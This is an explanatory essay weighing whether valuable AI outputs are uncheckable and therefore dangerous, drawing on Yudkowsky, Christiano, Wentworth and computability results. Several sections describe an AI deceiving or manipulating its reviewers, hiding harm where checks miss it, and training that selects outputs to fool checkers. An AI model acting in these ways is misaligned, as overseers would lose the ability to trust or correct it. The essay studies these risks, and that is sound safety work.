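# Are the most useful AI outputs dangerous because humans cannot check them?

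## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems produce proofs, computer programs, molecules and engineering designs, sometimes for people who could not have done the work themselves. Those people still have to decide whether to use the results. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI from causing serious harm, disagree about how well anyone can make that decision as the systems grow more capable.

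A pessimistic answer is that the most useful outputs of a very capable AI are useful because they contain something no person could have worked out, and that this also makes them dangerous, because no person can tell whether they are safe to use. The best-known proponent of this claim is Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He made it in 2022 about plans for an act large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world.

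Put generally, the claim has three links:

1. The most valuable outputs are novel, in the sense that people could not have produced them.
2. People cannot check novel outputs.
3. Relying on an output that nobody can check is dangerous.

Someone can accept any two of these and still reject the conclusion. An AI that answers a million routine letters is valuable without producing anything novel. A grandmaster may be unable to evaluate a chess program's best move, but the worst possible result is a lost game. Much of the disagreement also arises because the word "check" covers several different activities. A single example helps to distinguish them.

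### A microbe that breaks down plastic

Suppose a waste company asks an AI system for a bacterium that it can spray on landfill to break down polyethylene terephthalate (PET), the plastic in drinks bottles, and the system returns a complete genome. This example is hypothetical, but related work is under way. Xinhua's *Scientists use AI to identify enzymes that could degrade plastic pollutants* (2026) reports that researchers at Murdoch University in Australia are using machine learning to filter millions of enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in living things, for ones that might break down plastic. The benefit of such a bacterium would be large. *Engineering Escherichia coli for polyethylene terephthalate powder biodegradation* (2026) puts plastic production at 400 million tons a year and the share of plastic effectively recycled at about 9%.

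*Generation* is producing the genome. *Evaluation*, or checking, is judging by any method whether a given genome is good enough and safe enough to use, such as by reading it, growing the organism in a flask, asking a second AI, or looking up what became of the designer's earlier microbes. People usually expect evaluation to be easier because it starts with one genome, while generation has to search a vast number of possible ones. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training AI where no exact check exists, attributes the whole difference in difficulty to the effort of that search. Anyone with a reliable checker can in principle generate too, by proposing candidates and testing each one, but in practice there are far too many to test. DNA has four letters, so even a tiny genome of 5,000 letters allows 4^5,000 candidates, a number with about 3,000 digits.

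*Verification* means establishing a stated property with high confidence, so it is narrower than evaluation. A laboratory can verify that the microbe turns 90% of a PET film into its chemical building blocks within thirty days at 30 °C. If a panel of microbiologists reads the genome and votes that it looks harmless, the panel has evaluated the microbe but has not verified that it is harmless. Such votes can still be useful. *Rubric Curriculum RL* notes that selecting by approximate judgement raises the expected quality of the selected items but does not guarantee the quality of any particular one.

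A *specification* is the written or formal statement of what an artifact must do, here the sentence about 90% of the film. *Side effects* are everything the microbe causes that the specification does not mention. People can easily mistake a pass on the specification for evidence about the side effects. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking AI-produced research, guards against a related error by separating the claim an author makes, the artifact somebody actually runs, and the verdict the tool reports. A validated tool ensures that the verdict is right about the artifact, but no tool ensures that the artifact matches the claim. The waste company would claim that the microbe gets rid of plastic safely, but the laboratory ran a flask of film at 30 °C, and "90% degraded" is true of that flask.

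An *adversarial output* is one that a person or process has produced or selected so that its flaws escape the checker. An AI with hostile aims might do this on purpose, but it can also happen unintentionally. If developers train a design system on reviewers' approval, training removes the flaws that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this mechanism for AI-written safety research. Much of that research consists of hard-to-supervise tasks, meaning tasks that lack clear success criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

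### Five questions about the microbe

People have got some of the way towards designing such an organism. *Harnessing microbial power to degrade hydrocarbon‐based plastics* (2026) describes how protein engineers strengthened a natural compost enzyme with an extra chemical bridge, after which it worked at 72 °C and broke down up to 90% of PET bottles within ten hours. A free-living organism that did comparable work in a landfill, where it is cold and wet and other organisms already compete, would go well beyond that achievement. It is reasonable to suppose that an AI might find one where people had not.

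AI can also design whole genomes. Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026) reports that a team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University used two AI models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers successfully built 285 of the designs, and 16 of them produced viable phages. The failure rate of about 94%, which would be alarming in most engineering, did little harm here because a phage that does not work just fails to kill bacteria in a dish. The researchers did not have to understand the genomes to find the 16 that worked, some of which outperformed a natural phage in direct competition.

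People can confirm that the plastic-eating microbe works by adding plastic and measuring what comes off. If checking means confirming that an output does its job, then the second link, that people cannot check novel outputs, is false as stated. For the link to hold, it has to be about everything else the output does.

The microbe's other effects are much harder to foresee, as a real enzyme shows. Lerner, Casaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bacterial family-VIII esterase displays dual activities*, studied forest soil microbes that were breaking down a new kind of polyester and identified one of the enzymes that can do it. In the test tube, the purified enzyme released the polyester's building blocks. It also destroyed almost all the penicillin G within 24 hours, and its measured activity on penicillin was about eighteen times its activity on the polyester. For comparison, they tested PETase,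 the best-known PET-degrading enzyme, which released similar amounts of the building blocks from the same polyester but did not break down penicillin.

Both enzymes would meet a specification written in terms of that polyester. A company that picked the wrong one might spread antibiotic resistance along with its product, even if the product passed every test of how well it breaks down plastic.

No AI designed this enzyme, and the researchers did catch the second activity. They knew what to test for because the enzyme's predicted structure resembled that of β-lactamases, the enzymes bacteria use to disable penicillin. A design unlike anything in nature might offer no such clue. *From prompts to genomes* (Wicaksono and Parikesit, 2026) makes the general point that as AI-written DNA sequences move away from known relatives, evidence from similarity gets weaker and the need for functional tests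 gets stronger. This is the best support the example gives to the second link, but it is only partial. A careful laboratory could test every candidate against a standard panel of antibiotics, whether or not it looked suspicious, and would then catch this particular problem even in a wholly novel design. It would still miss effects that nobody thought to include in the panel.

Whether a trial is safe depends on where it takes place. Lerner and colleagues measured degradation in one-gram samples of soil inside sealed vials. The company could test its microbe the same way at little risk, but it would learn only what the microbe does in a vial. A landfill has rain, gulls and neighboring farmland. To find out what the microbe does there, somebody eventually has to release it there, and because bacteria multiply, a bad result may not be reversible. Larger contained trials reduce the difference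 between the vial and the landfill but don't remove it.

The designer's record helps somewhat. If the same AI system has already designed two hundred enzymes for recycling plants and none has caused trouble, that is decent evidence of competence. But an enzyme in a steel tank does not reproduce or pass genes to its neighbours, so none of the two hundred could have failed in the way people worry about. A record of two hundred released microbes would be far more relevant, but somebody would have had to release the first one without that record.

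### When using unchecked work pays

Even if all five answers were discouraging, it would not follow that using the microbe is dangerous. That depends on the odds and on the stakes. Let B be the benefit if the output is good, L the loss if it is bad, and p the probability that it is good. Measure B and L against what happens if the company leaves the microbe in the freezer. The expected value of using it unchecked is

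pB − (1 − p)L,

which is positive only if

p > L/(B + L).

With B = 1 and L = 5, p must exceed 0.83, so a designer who is right nine times in ten is good enough. People often rely on unchecked work when the stakes are like this. With B = 1 and L = 1,000, p must exceed 0.999, and relying on the same designer has an expected value of 0.9 − 100, or about −99. The output is equally novel and opaque in both cases, so the third link needs a premise about stakes that its short form leaves out.

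It also needs something about p. People can use a threshold of 0.999 only if they can tell 0.999 from 0.99. If nobody can check the output, they must judge this from something else, such as the designer's record or an understanding of how the design system works.

The threshold can change a lot when acting is compared with not acting. Yudkowsky expects everyone to die on the present course, and in the same MIRI text he accepts a powerful AI that completes the necessary task with less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. The threshold also depends on who bears the loss. If the microbe could do 1,000 units of damage but the company would pay for only 5 of them, the company's own threshold is 0.83, so it releases the microbe at p = 0.9.

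Now add a check. Suppose it passes every good output and catches a share d of the bad ones. Good outputs then pass with probability p, and bad ones slip through with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), so the probability that a passed output is good is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d)).

With p = 0.9 and d = 0.9, this comes to 0.9/0.91, or about 0.99. The check cuts the chance of a bad microbe from one in ten to roughly one in ninety, which is still too high when L = 1,000. To reach 0.999 with the same p, the check would have to catch more than 99.1% of bad designs.

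This assumes that the bad outputs are like those used to measure d. Suppose instead that one design in ten is still bad, but some process has already selected every bad design that reaches the company to pass the check. The check catches none of them, so d is effectively zero and the formula gives back 0.9. The table shows the decision for three sizes of loss, with B = 1 and p = 0.9.

| Loss L | Needed probability | No check (0.90) | Passed the check (0.99) | Passed, but bad designs selected to pass (0.90) |
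|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.83 | use | use | use |
| 50 | 0.98 | do not use | use | do not use |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | do not use | do not use | do not use |

In the middle row, a company that still believes d = 0.9 expects to gain about 0.4 from each microbe that passes, but it actually loses about 4 on average. Without a check, it would have left the microbe in the freezer, so a check that used to work now does more harm than having none.

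How often real checks fail in this way is an empirical matter. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) says that a verifier's acceptances must track the truth, that verification must take far less effort than generation, and that a generator trained against the verifier must not be able to systematically win approval for false claims. It argues that human raters and AI judges all fail the last requirement under enough optimisation pressure. The paper also reports a more favourable result under milder conditions. In a simulation, a judge whose scores correlated only 0.5 with true quality picked the candidate it scored highest out of 4,096, and achieved about half the improvement that a perfect judge would have. A mediocre judge is therefore quite valuable as long as its mistakes are random and nobody is exploiting them. However, that improvement is an average, and it matters little when a single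 bad pick means a loss of 1,000.

### Four positions

Yudkowsky holds that usefulness and danger are inherently linked, because an output powerful enough to change the world's course must draw on facts that people lack, so they cannot work out its consequences. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, called this "probably wrong and clearly overconfident" in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), arguing that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every field of research and development. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro propose in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that people rely only on systems that come with a machine-checkable proof, so that they need to understand only the specification and the proof checker. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the danger comes from firms' choices, since firms find it "privately rational"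 to deploy unverified work when automation gets cheap and human checking stays expensive.

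## The case that usefulness and danger cannot be separated

In "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list on MIRI's website of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky argues that the first group to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work people can, would achieve little by making it weak and harmless. He expects about five more groups to be able to destroy the world two years later. A sponge is harmless too, he writes, but building one would not stop a competitor from ending the world six months later. So he thinks the first group needs its AI to do something large enough to stop everyone else, which he calls a *pivotal act*.

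His usual example is burning every GPU, the type of chip that AI runs on. He doesn't advocate this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power a pivotal act takes. The people who want to stop the others are at about the same level as them, so if they could do it without help, they could do it today. They can't, so he concludes that any pivotal act must rely on something they were not close to working out.

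### Why nobody could check the plan

Three items on the list explain why people could not check such a plan before carrying it out. One is that an AGI smarter than its operators in some field considers options that they don't, so they can neither go through the possibilities it examined nor see all the consequences of the one it picked. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, had already pointed out that even a program less competent than people overall can surprise them if it searches where they search badly. The problem disappears in a small enough domain. For example, an adult who knows the basic strategy of tic-tac-toe can always draw against a perfect player.

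Inspecting an AI output doesn't reveal whether its effects will be good, because those effects also depend on a huge and only partly known environment. The engineers who filled refrigerators and air conditioners with chlorofluorocarbons in the 1930s understood how the machines cooled air, but they didn't know that the gas would thin the ozone layer. Chemists worked that out only in the 1970s.

If an AGI finds a pivotal act that people could not have found, it knows at least one thing they didn't, which is that this sequence of actions leads to the result they want. Yudkowsky infers that people's own knowledge won't be enough to work out all the results of those actions. His main conclusion is therefore that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable", meaning none that people could check first and then safely use to save the world.

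That inference is too quick as it stands. If nobody in the room knows the combination of a locked safe, anyone can still check a proposed one by trying it on the dial. A missing fact prevents checking only if people need that fact to interpret what they are looking at. A later item on Yudkowsky's list uses an air conditioner as an example of this. Someone in the thirteenth century who was shown a correct design wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design exploits laws of physics they have never heard of.

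The 2015 version of the example, set in the eleventh century, specifies that nobody runs the machine and nobody explains it, which the later version leaves implicit. Both conditions matter a lot. A medieval householder who saw the air conditioner running would soon notice that it cools the room. An explanation would also help. According to *strong uncontainability*, a definition of the idea on the online forum LessWrong, people from the tenth century would not expect the blueprint to work until somebody told them how pressure relates to temperature.

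Yudkowsky argues that people can't safely check a plan for a pivotal act by running it or by relying on the AI's explanations. In his view, running the plan is the first critical try, when a mistake is fatal. In a September 2021 online chat with invited researchers, which MIRI later published, one participant suggested that people might be able to check an AI's arguments or proofs that a design was trustworthy, even if they could produce neither the design nor the arguments. Yudkowsky replied that an untrustworthy superintelligence could argue convincingly for false conclusions. He also expected it to be able to manipulate its readers in ways he wouldn't understand even after being told what had happened. People would therefore need a reason to trust the system before reading its arguments.

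He uses the air conditioner the same way on the MIRI list, where the poorly understood domain is the human mind. People know that their brains have odd weaknesses, such as susceptibility to optical illusions and hypnosis, but they don't know what others there might be. A message could affect the person checking it through one of these unknown weaknesses.

Yudkowsky also qualified his claim in the 2021 chat. He said that an AGI that built advanced molecular machines on request would be powerful enough to save the world, provided that some method other than people vetting its outputs had already made it safe. So he accepts that powerful outputs could be safe, but he holds that checking them cannot make them safe, and he thinks nobody has another method that works.

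### Expecting a win without predicting the moves

*What is Vinge's principle?*, an introductory article on AI safety, traces part of the argument to a rule from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The rule is that characters can't be much smarter than their authors, because an author would have to be that smart to know how the character thinks.

Yudkowsky applied this idea to machines, using the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making the predicted moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted all its moves, but they could still be confident about the result. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains that as people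 become surer of a chess program's power, they become surer that it will win but less sure of its next move. A companion entry, *Vingean uncertainty*, rejects the idea that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

Vinge's point supports only part of the structural view, because it is about predicting a move that nobody has seen yet, whereas a checker has the move in front of them. A club chess player can often confirm that a queen sacrifice forces mate in three once it is on the board, even if they would never have found it themselves. Other strong moves bring an advantage only thirty moves later, for reasons the same player could not follow. Vinge's point does not settle which kind of move a pivotal output would resemble.

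The chess example shows how much depends on knowing what the machine is trying to do. Deep Blue's programmers could welcome moves they didn't understand because they knew it was trying to win, and they wanted it to win. If nobody knows the goal of a much stronger player, the same reasoning suggests only that the player will probably achieve it.

### The restatement of 2025

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares apply the view to a different output, a solution to the alignment problem. This is the problem of making a very capable AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and AI companies hope to have AI systems solve it. The book's main objection is that an AI at merely human level could not solve the problem, and people could not trust an AI more capable than humanity's geniuses until somebody had solved alignment.

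*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, the book's online supplement, calls the difficulty of checking a "secondary argument". The argument is that any AI able to solve alignment would also be strategic and able to deceive, so researchers would be very unlikely to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, or honest solutions from traps. Rejecting every proposal in which developers find a flaw doesn't fix this, because they will eventually receive one that is too complicated for them to find its flaw.

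Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that AI researchers already fail to tell good alignment plans from bad ones, even though everyone involved is human, nobody is trying to fool them and they have years to think. Their examples are plans they reject, so a reader who finds those plans reasonable won't see any failure of judgement. But the disagreement itself is some evidence of poor judgement. If experts argue for years about whether a plan would work, at least one side is judging badly, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

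Another comparison in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* involves advice that anyone with a calculator can check. In 2025 banks still demanded short passwords full of symbols, although a well-known cartoon had published the arithmetic against them in 2011. At a thousand guesses a second, a typical password of that kind lasts three days, and one made of four ordinary words lasts 550 years. The book's explanation is that executives don't know which experts to believe, or that secure passwords may not matter much to profits. That is a reason to worry about AI companies, but it has little to do with outputs that humans can't understand.

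The book still contrasts outcomes with details. *Book Review*, a long review on LessWrong, quotes its distinction between the predictable aspects of the future and "impossibly hard calls". But the practical conclusion has changed. In 2022 Yudkowsky thought that restraint by the leading groups would only postpone disaster unless progress in computing stopped worldwide. According to *Book Review*, the book concludes that nobody should be allowed to try to build a superintelligence. If governments can enforce that, nobody needs an unchecked plan from an AI to save the world, and people's inability to check such plans becomes a reason to wait.

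### A strong version and a weak one

The strong version of the structural view is that no pivotal act is both checkable and sufficient. A weaker version is that the more valuable an output is, the less able people tend to be to judge it. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* comes close to the weaker version. It argues that systems smarter than their overseers are hard to oversee because ground truth is lacking, and that oversight should not be that hard when a person can read a transcript of what an AI did and see directly whether anything is wrong with it.

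Because the strong version is universal, one counterexample would refute it. It also depends on several premises that the weak version can do without:

- **The world needs a pivotal act soon.** In the 2021 chat a participant proposed designing molecular machines the slow way, with AI speeding up only the steps that people know how to check. Yudkowsky's main objection was that somebody using stolen code would end the world some fifty years of research before this paid off, though he also doubted that the faster steps would stay faithful to the slow ones. On the MIRI list he says that none of the difficulties would be insoluble given a hundred years and unlimited retries.
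- **No incomplete check is good enough.** People will always miss something in a plan that changes the world, and the strong version requires that what they miss could be fatal and is likely enough to be there.
- **The AI's aims are bad, or nobody knows what they are.** If people already knew that the AI wanted what they want and was competent, they could follow its plan as a patient follows a doctor's.

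Yudkowsky's own writing shows how much the argument depends on its premise about the AI's aims. He says that if people got a textbook from a hundred years in the future, containing all the simple ideas that actually work, they could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He expects them to use it successfully even though it would be full of things nobody today could have worked out. They can do so because the thought experiment guarantees that the textbook is right. Readers would have no such guarantee about a textbook written by an AI with unknown aims.

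The strong version of the argument requires either an AI with bad aims or a selection process that leaves only the flaws reviewers miss. Training a design system on reviewers' approval can have that effect even if the system isn't hostile.

The weak version assumes less, but it doesn't establish that the most useful outputs are dangerous. In the waste company example, nine in ten designs are good. If the company's check catches 90% of the bad ones, using a design that passes is worthwhile as long as the possible loss is less than 90 times the benefit. If more ambitious designs are harder to judge and the check catches only half of the bad ones, the limit falls to 18 times the benefit. With no check at all, it is 9 times. An output can therefore become much harder to check before it is too dangerous to use. For danger to rise with usefulness, the possible loss has to grow faster than the benefit,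 or the designs have to become less reliable.

Yudkowsky's pessimism about aims changes these numbers drastically. If, for illustration, only one plan in a hundred is good, a plan that passes the 90% check has about a 9% chance of being good. For an accepted plan to be as likely good as bad, the check would have to catch 99% of the bad ones, including any that an AI designed to get past it. Much of his disagreement with more optimistic researchers is therefore about how likely a plan is to be good before anyone checks it.

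### Foreseeing every effect and judging well enough

The argument also changes its standard along the way. People can't work out all the results of an AGI's plan, or even of a new bus timetable, but they only need to know whether the plan is good enough to carry out. Yudkowsky himself requires only justified belief that a pivotally useful AGI will not kill literally everyone. People can sometimes establish something that broad without tracing each effect. In an example from Yudkowsky's 2015 article, a chess novice can't imagine every move a chess program might play but knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

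His defenders could reply that a pivotal act is different because of its scale. People often limit the harm an output can do by limiting what it can affect, for example by running a program on a computer with no network connection. They can't confine a pivotal act this way, because it has to affect the whole world to count as one. The plan must therefore be able to do enormous harm, so misjudging it could be disastrous, but this doesn't yet show that people would misjudge it.

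Failing to foresee all of a plan's effects is more likely to mean failing to judge the plan well enough when the planner is an adversary. If the planner makes only honest mistakes, a reviewer who overlooks 5% of the effects will usually miss nothing terrible. But a planner who wants to cause harm will put it in the 5% that the reviewer overlooks.

Yudkowsky writes on the MIRI list that an AI whose actions people could fully understand in advance would have to be much weaker than humans in that domain. He argues that people could not fully understand in advance even the actions of an unaligned human who was as smart as they are and trying to fool them. The difficulty therefore begins once an AI is as capable as humans, well before superintelligence.

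The comparison is a good argument against expecting to read a plan and be certain about it. It is less convincing against someone who only wants good odds, because people deal with clever liars all the time. Auditors catch some embezzlers who are as smart as they are, partly because the auditor chooses which records to ask for and the embezzler has to keep all of them consistent. If Christiano is right that judging work is much easier than producing it, checkers would keep that advantage over planners somewhat smarter than themselves. But auditors also miss some embezzlers. Companies and countries survive this because one embezzler can do only limited damage, while the damage in Yudkowsky's example has no such limit.

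### Plans people already follow

A plan can be safe enough to use even when people can't fully trace its effects. People rely on such plans every day. A patient agrees to an operation without being able to follow the surgeon's reasoning, and a central bank changes interest rates although no economist can predict all the effects.

Proponents of the structural view reply that these planners are human. A surgeon considers roughly the same options as other surgeons and makes the sorts of mistakes they know to look for. Surgeons also have ordinary human reasons for not wanting a patient to die. Yudkowsky describes how AI thinks as "utterly alien on a staggering scale", so he would not expect any of this to apply to AI.

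The difference in motives seems to matter more than the difference in limits. Penicillin came from a mould and evolved without any human involvement, yet doctors have used it widely since the 1940s. They could learn from trials because the mould had no interest in the results. An AI trained largely on human writing is probably less alien than a mould, but it could have a reason to look safe when it isn't. Being able to find out what an AI is aiming at may therefore matter more than being able to follow its plans. Yudkowsky doubted in 2022 that people could find out its aims either. He argued that an AI which understood its situation could choose its visible behaviour to mislead them, and that nobody knew how to read its intentions from the numbers inside it.

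## The case that judging work stays easier than producing it

Christiano's 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list does not require anybody to know what an AI wants. He argues that people could check many of the outputs that matter most, including contributions to alignment research, because in nearly all research and development it is much easier to judge a piece of work than to produce it. Asked for examples from different fields, he gave these:

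- A mediocre theoretical computer scientist can recognise an important new concept without being able to come up with one. In machine learning, a judge usually needs more than the paper contains, such as the code or an independent replication.
- Checking software takes less work than writing it, provided that the judge can use the software and the author explains it clearly and supplies good tests.
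- Seeing that general relativity explains the known phenomena is much easier than coming up with general relativity.
- Telling whether a computer chip is good is much easier than building one if the judge can run experiments on it. Christiano thinks the same is almost certainly true of judging only the design and the manufacturing process, though he has less first-hand experience of that.

He extends the claim to philosophy and to ideas about alignment, where he admits that the evidence is less objective.

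A laboratory can run a new chip for a month at almost no risk, but Yudkowsky's objection is about plans that nobody can safely try out first. The theoretical papers and the chip design are better evidence against him because people judge them mostly by reading.

### The interval between producing and judging

Suppose the best people in a field can solve problems up to difficulty 50 and judge solutions up to difficulty 80. An AI at level 65 can then solve problems that no person can, and people can still tell its good solutions from its bad ones. AI solutions to problems between 50 and 80 are novel, useful and checkable, so the claim that people can't check novel outputs is false in that range, though Yudkowsky would be right about problems above 80.

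The numbers are invented, and a single scale is a simplification. An AI at 65 in chip design might be at 90 in persuasion, and its explanations could then mislead judges who would have been able to evaluate the design without them. How long the interval lasts also matters. Christiano expects fairly gradual progress, with people using each advance before the next one arrives, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. At five levels a year, an AI takes six years to go from 50 to 80. If it starts improving itself and covers the same distance in a month, people will hardly have time to use what it produces.

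Outputs at level 65 may also be too limited for a pivotal act. Christiano dislikes that concept and doesn't think a single output has to save the world. A significant part of his optimism comes from weaker AI systems that help with alignment research, which people can judge one piece at a time.

### What P ≠ NP would show

People who share Christiano's intuition often appeal to the conjecture in computer science that P does not equal NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can answer quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which, whenever the answer is yes, some piece of evidence exists that a computer can check quickly.

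For example, a computer might be asked whether three colours are enough to colour a flat map of 100 countries so that no neighbours match. To check a proposed colouring, it only has to compare neighbours, and such a map has at most 294 neighbouring pairs. If it had to find a colouring by trying every possibility, it might have to test 3^100 of them, a number with 48 digits. There are cleverer methods, but no known method is fast for all maps, and none exists if P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, as Jan Leike notes in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay he wrote while leading alignment work at OpenAI.

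A proof of P ≠ NP would show that, for some problems, the hardest cases are much harder to solve than to check. But NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, therefore reads the conjecture as the claim that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which he finds much less impressive.

For NP problems, a "yes" can also be easier to check than a "no". A valid colouring proves that three colours are enough for a map, but there is no known type of short proof that works for every map that needs more. Showing that a program is safe is often like the second case, because it means ruling out every harmful input, whereas one such input is enough to show that the program is dangerous.

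Most things that people buy or commission aren't formal problems. Wentworth's example is a refrigerator. He can't write a formula that is true exactly when a given refrigerator is the best one for him by his own long-term values. If an AI gave him a proof that it was, he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about those values. P ≠ NP has no bearing on such cases, so Christiano's claim about chips and papers has to rest on experience.

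For a fixed yes-or-no question, checking an answer can't be harder than finding it, because the checker can ignore the proposed answer and solve the question from scratch. This argument doesn't apply to Wentworth's counterexample, because there the producer chooses the question.

### Programs that halt

Judging work can be impossible even when producing it is trivial. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, takes only a single line that prints a word. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts. If one could, somebody could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if the answer is "runs forever". The algorithm would then be wrong about that program.

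Christiano replied that the same problem arises with piles of sand. If he asks for a pile more than six inches tall, anybody can make a twelve-inch pile. Somebody could also bring him one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, and he would need very precise instruments and some philosophy about what "tall" means to judge it, so he would just ask for a taller pile. Similarly, if he wanted a program that halts and received one that searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one, he would send it back.

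A judge doesn't need to settle the hard cases as long as there are enough clearly good ones. This argument is convincing for halting programs, because writing one that clearly halts requires nothing extra from the producer. For AI outputs, it depends on whether the valuable ones can also be clearly good. If every sufficiently powerful plan is a borderline case, a judge who rejects borderline cases is safe but gets nothing useful.

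Wentworth replied that borderline cases are only one source of trouble. Checking also gets hard when a property has to hold for every input, and when someone is looking for cases that fool the judge. An adversary who learns that the judge accepts only clearly good programs will look for bad programs that seem clearly good. Wentworth thinks people rarely notice this in everyday life because ordinary judges don't have to catch everything. He expects that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence.

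Christiano answered that nobody would then be competent to write papers either. He also thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching fraud, not a very high one. As with the embezzlers, that chance is enough only if people can survive the frauds they miss.

Christiano's reply about security is stronger. Wentworth had said that writing secure software is easier than verifying that a given piece of software is secure. Christiano agrees about arbitrary software, because an attacker can concentrate on one hidden flaw while a defender has to cover everything. But he argues that although flaws are hard to find, they are usually easy to confirm once someone points them out, and he expects other AI systems to do much of the finding. He asked for an example of a software vulnerability that people struggle to confirm even after seeing it.

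Wentworth thought people would mostly fail to notice such examples, so not having seen any is weak evidence that they are rare. He pointed to juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though each side has a lawyer to expose flaws in the other's case. Christiano replied that difficulty comes in degrees. One can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and in software a doubter can test whether a flaw is real by carrying out the attack. He had looked at entries from a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking C code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once somebody pointed them out.

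Christiano's side of this exchange is more convincing for software, where a demonstration can settle a dispute. A jury has no such test, and neither do people reading a plan they can't try. His answer also depends on a critic who can find the flaw and is willing to report it.

### Rice's theorem and programs built to be checked

Rice's theorem, published by Henry Rice in 1953, extends the halting result to any property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. Never giving a harmful answer is one such property, so people sometimes conclude that nobody can verify the safety of an advanced AI.

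Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that no procedure for certifying very general AI systems as safe can meet three requirements at once. Roughly, it would have to approve no unsafe system, approve every safe one, and finish in a reasonable time. Somebody who sends back every unclear program gives up the second requirement. The paper describes this option, in which an AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts. The AI then can't take some safe and legitimate actions because their proofs are too complex.

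*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, by Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same theorem because the theorem applies to *arbitrary* systems. Developers can instead start from a few components that they have proved to have a property and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which gives infinitely many systems with that property. For example, each layer of an ordinary feed-forward neural network does a fixed amount of computation, so any finite stack of layers halts. In principle, somebody could then check the network's output for every input.

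In practice they couldn't, because an input of only 300 bits has about 2 × 10^90 possible values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Melo and colleagues suggest running a "judge function" on each output instead and replacing anything it rejects with a harmless default. This guarantees that every output satisfies the judge function, but they acknowledge that the main difficulty is defining it. For a novel plan, a correct judge function would already solve the problem that Yudkowsky and Christiano are arguing about.

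Gumbau Mezquita objects that this approach certifies one fixed system, while an AI that rewrites itself keeps becoming a different one. No algorithm can determine for every system whether it will still be safe after its next rewrite. But developers could still reject any rewrite that doesn't come with a safety proof, and accept the delay while each new version is certified.

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) measured how much a gatekeeper's success depends on the adversary. The study generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, and about 1.6% broke the rule that a program must never perform one forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a gatekeeper that watched each one for eight steps missed 30.2% of the violators, while one that watched for 32 steps missed 0.2%. Gatekeepers that watched for 128 steps or more caught every violator,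 whatever the program's length.

The same study then tested each gatekeeper on programs built to run that gatekeeper on themselves and do the opposite of its verdict. The gatekeeper that ran each program for its full time limit was always right. Seven faster gatekeepers, including one that ran the program for half the limit and one that searched the program's text for the forbidden operation, were wrong every time.

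Tiny random programs are a poor model of what an AI would write, so the percentages don't apply to AI output. The contrast still supports Wentworth's point that the adversary causes most of the difficulty. These adversarial programs also contain the gatekeeper's own code, which a developer can keep from an AI. But a system that gets enough feedback might still learn to predict the gatekeeper's verdicts.

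Pérez-Acle also shows that a cautious gatekeeper rejects some safe programs. The gatekeeper can choose to admit only programs from a checkable list that contains nothing forbidden, as some operating systems already do for small programs that run inside their core. In a separate test on very small machines, the simplest such list admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states but only 47.3% of those with five. That list was deliberately crude, and a better one would reject fewer safe machines. Rice's theorem doesn't limit how useful the admitted programs can be, so it doesn't show that the most valuable programs are uncheckable.

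### Flaws that nobody thinks to look for

Wentworth's broader disagreement with Christiano is about ordinary goods. He says that if he thoroughly researched a random item in his house, such as his keyboard, chair or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws, because flaws that buyers don't notice don't affect what they buy. For example, if his screen is at a slightly wrong height, he adjusts his neck without thinking, and when it hurts hours later he has to work out why.

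Leike's 2022 essay contains a similar case, although he sides with Christiano. He notes that buyers can compare smartphones well without being able to build one, but that the nutritional supplement market is often full of poor products. Many don't contain what is on the label, and buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to find out.

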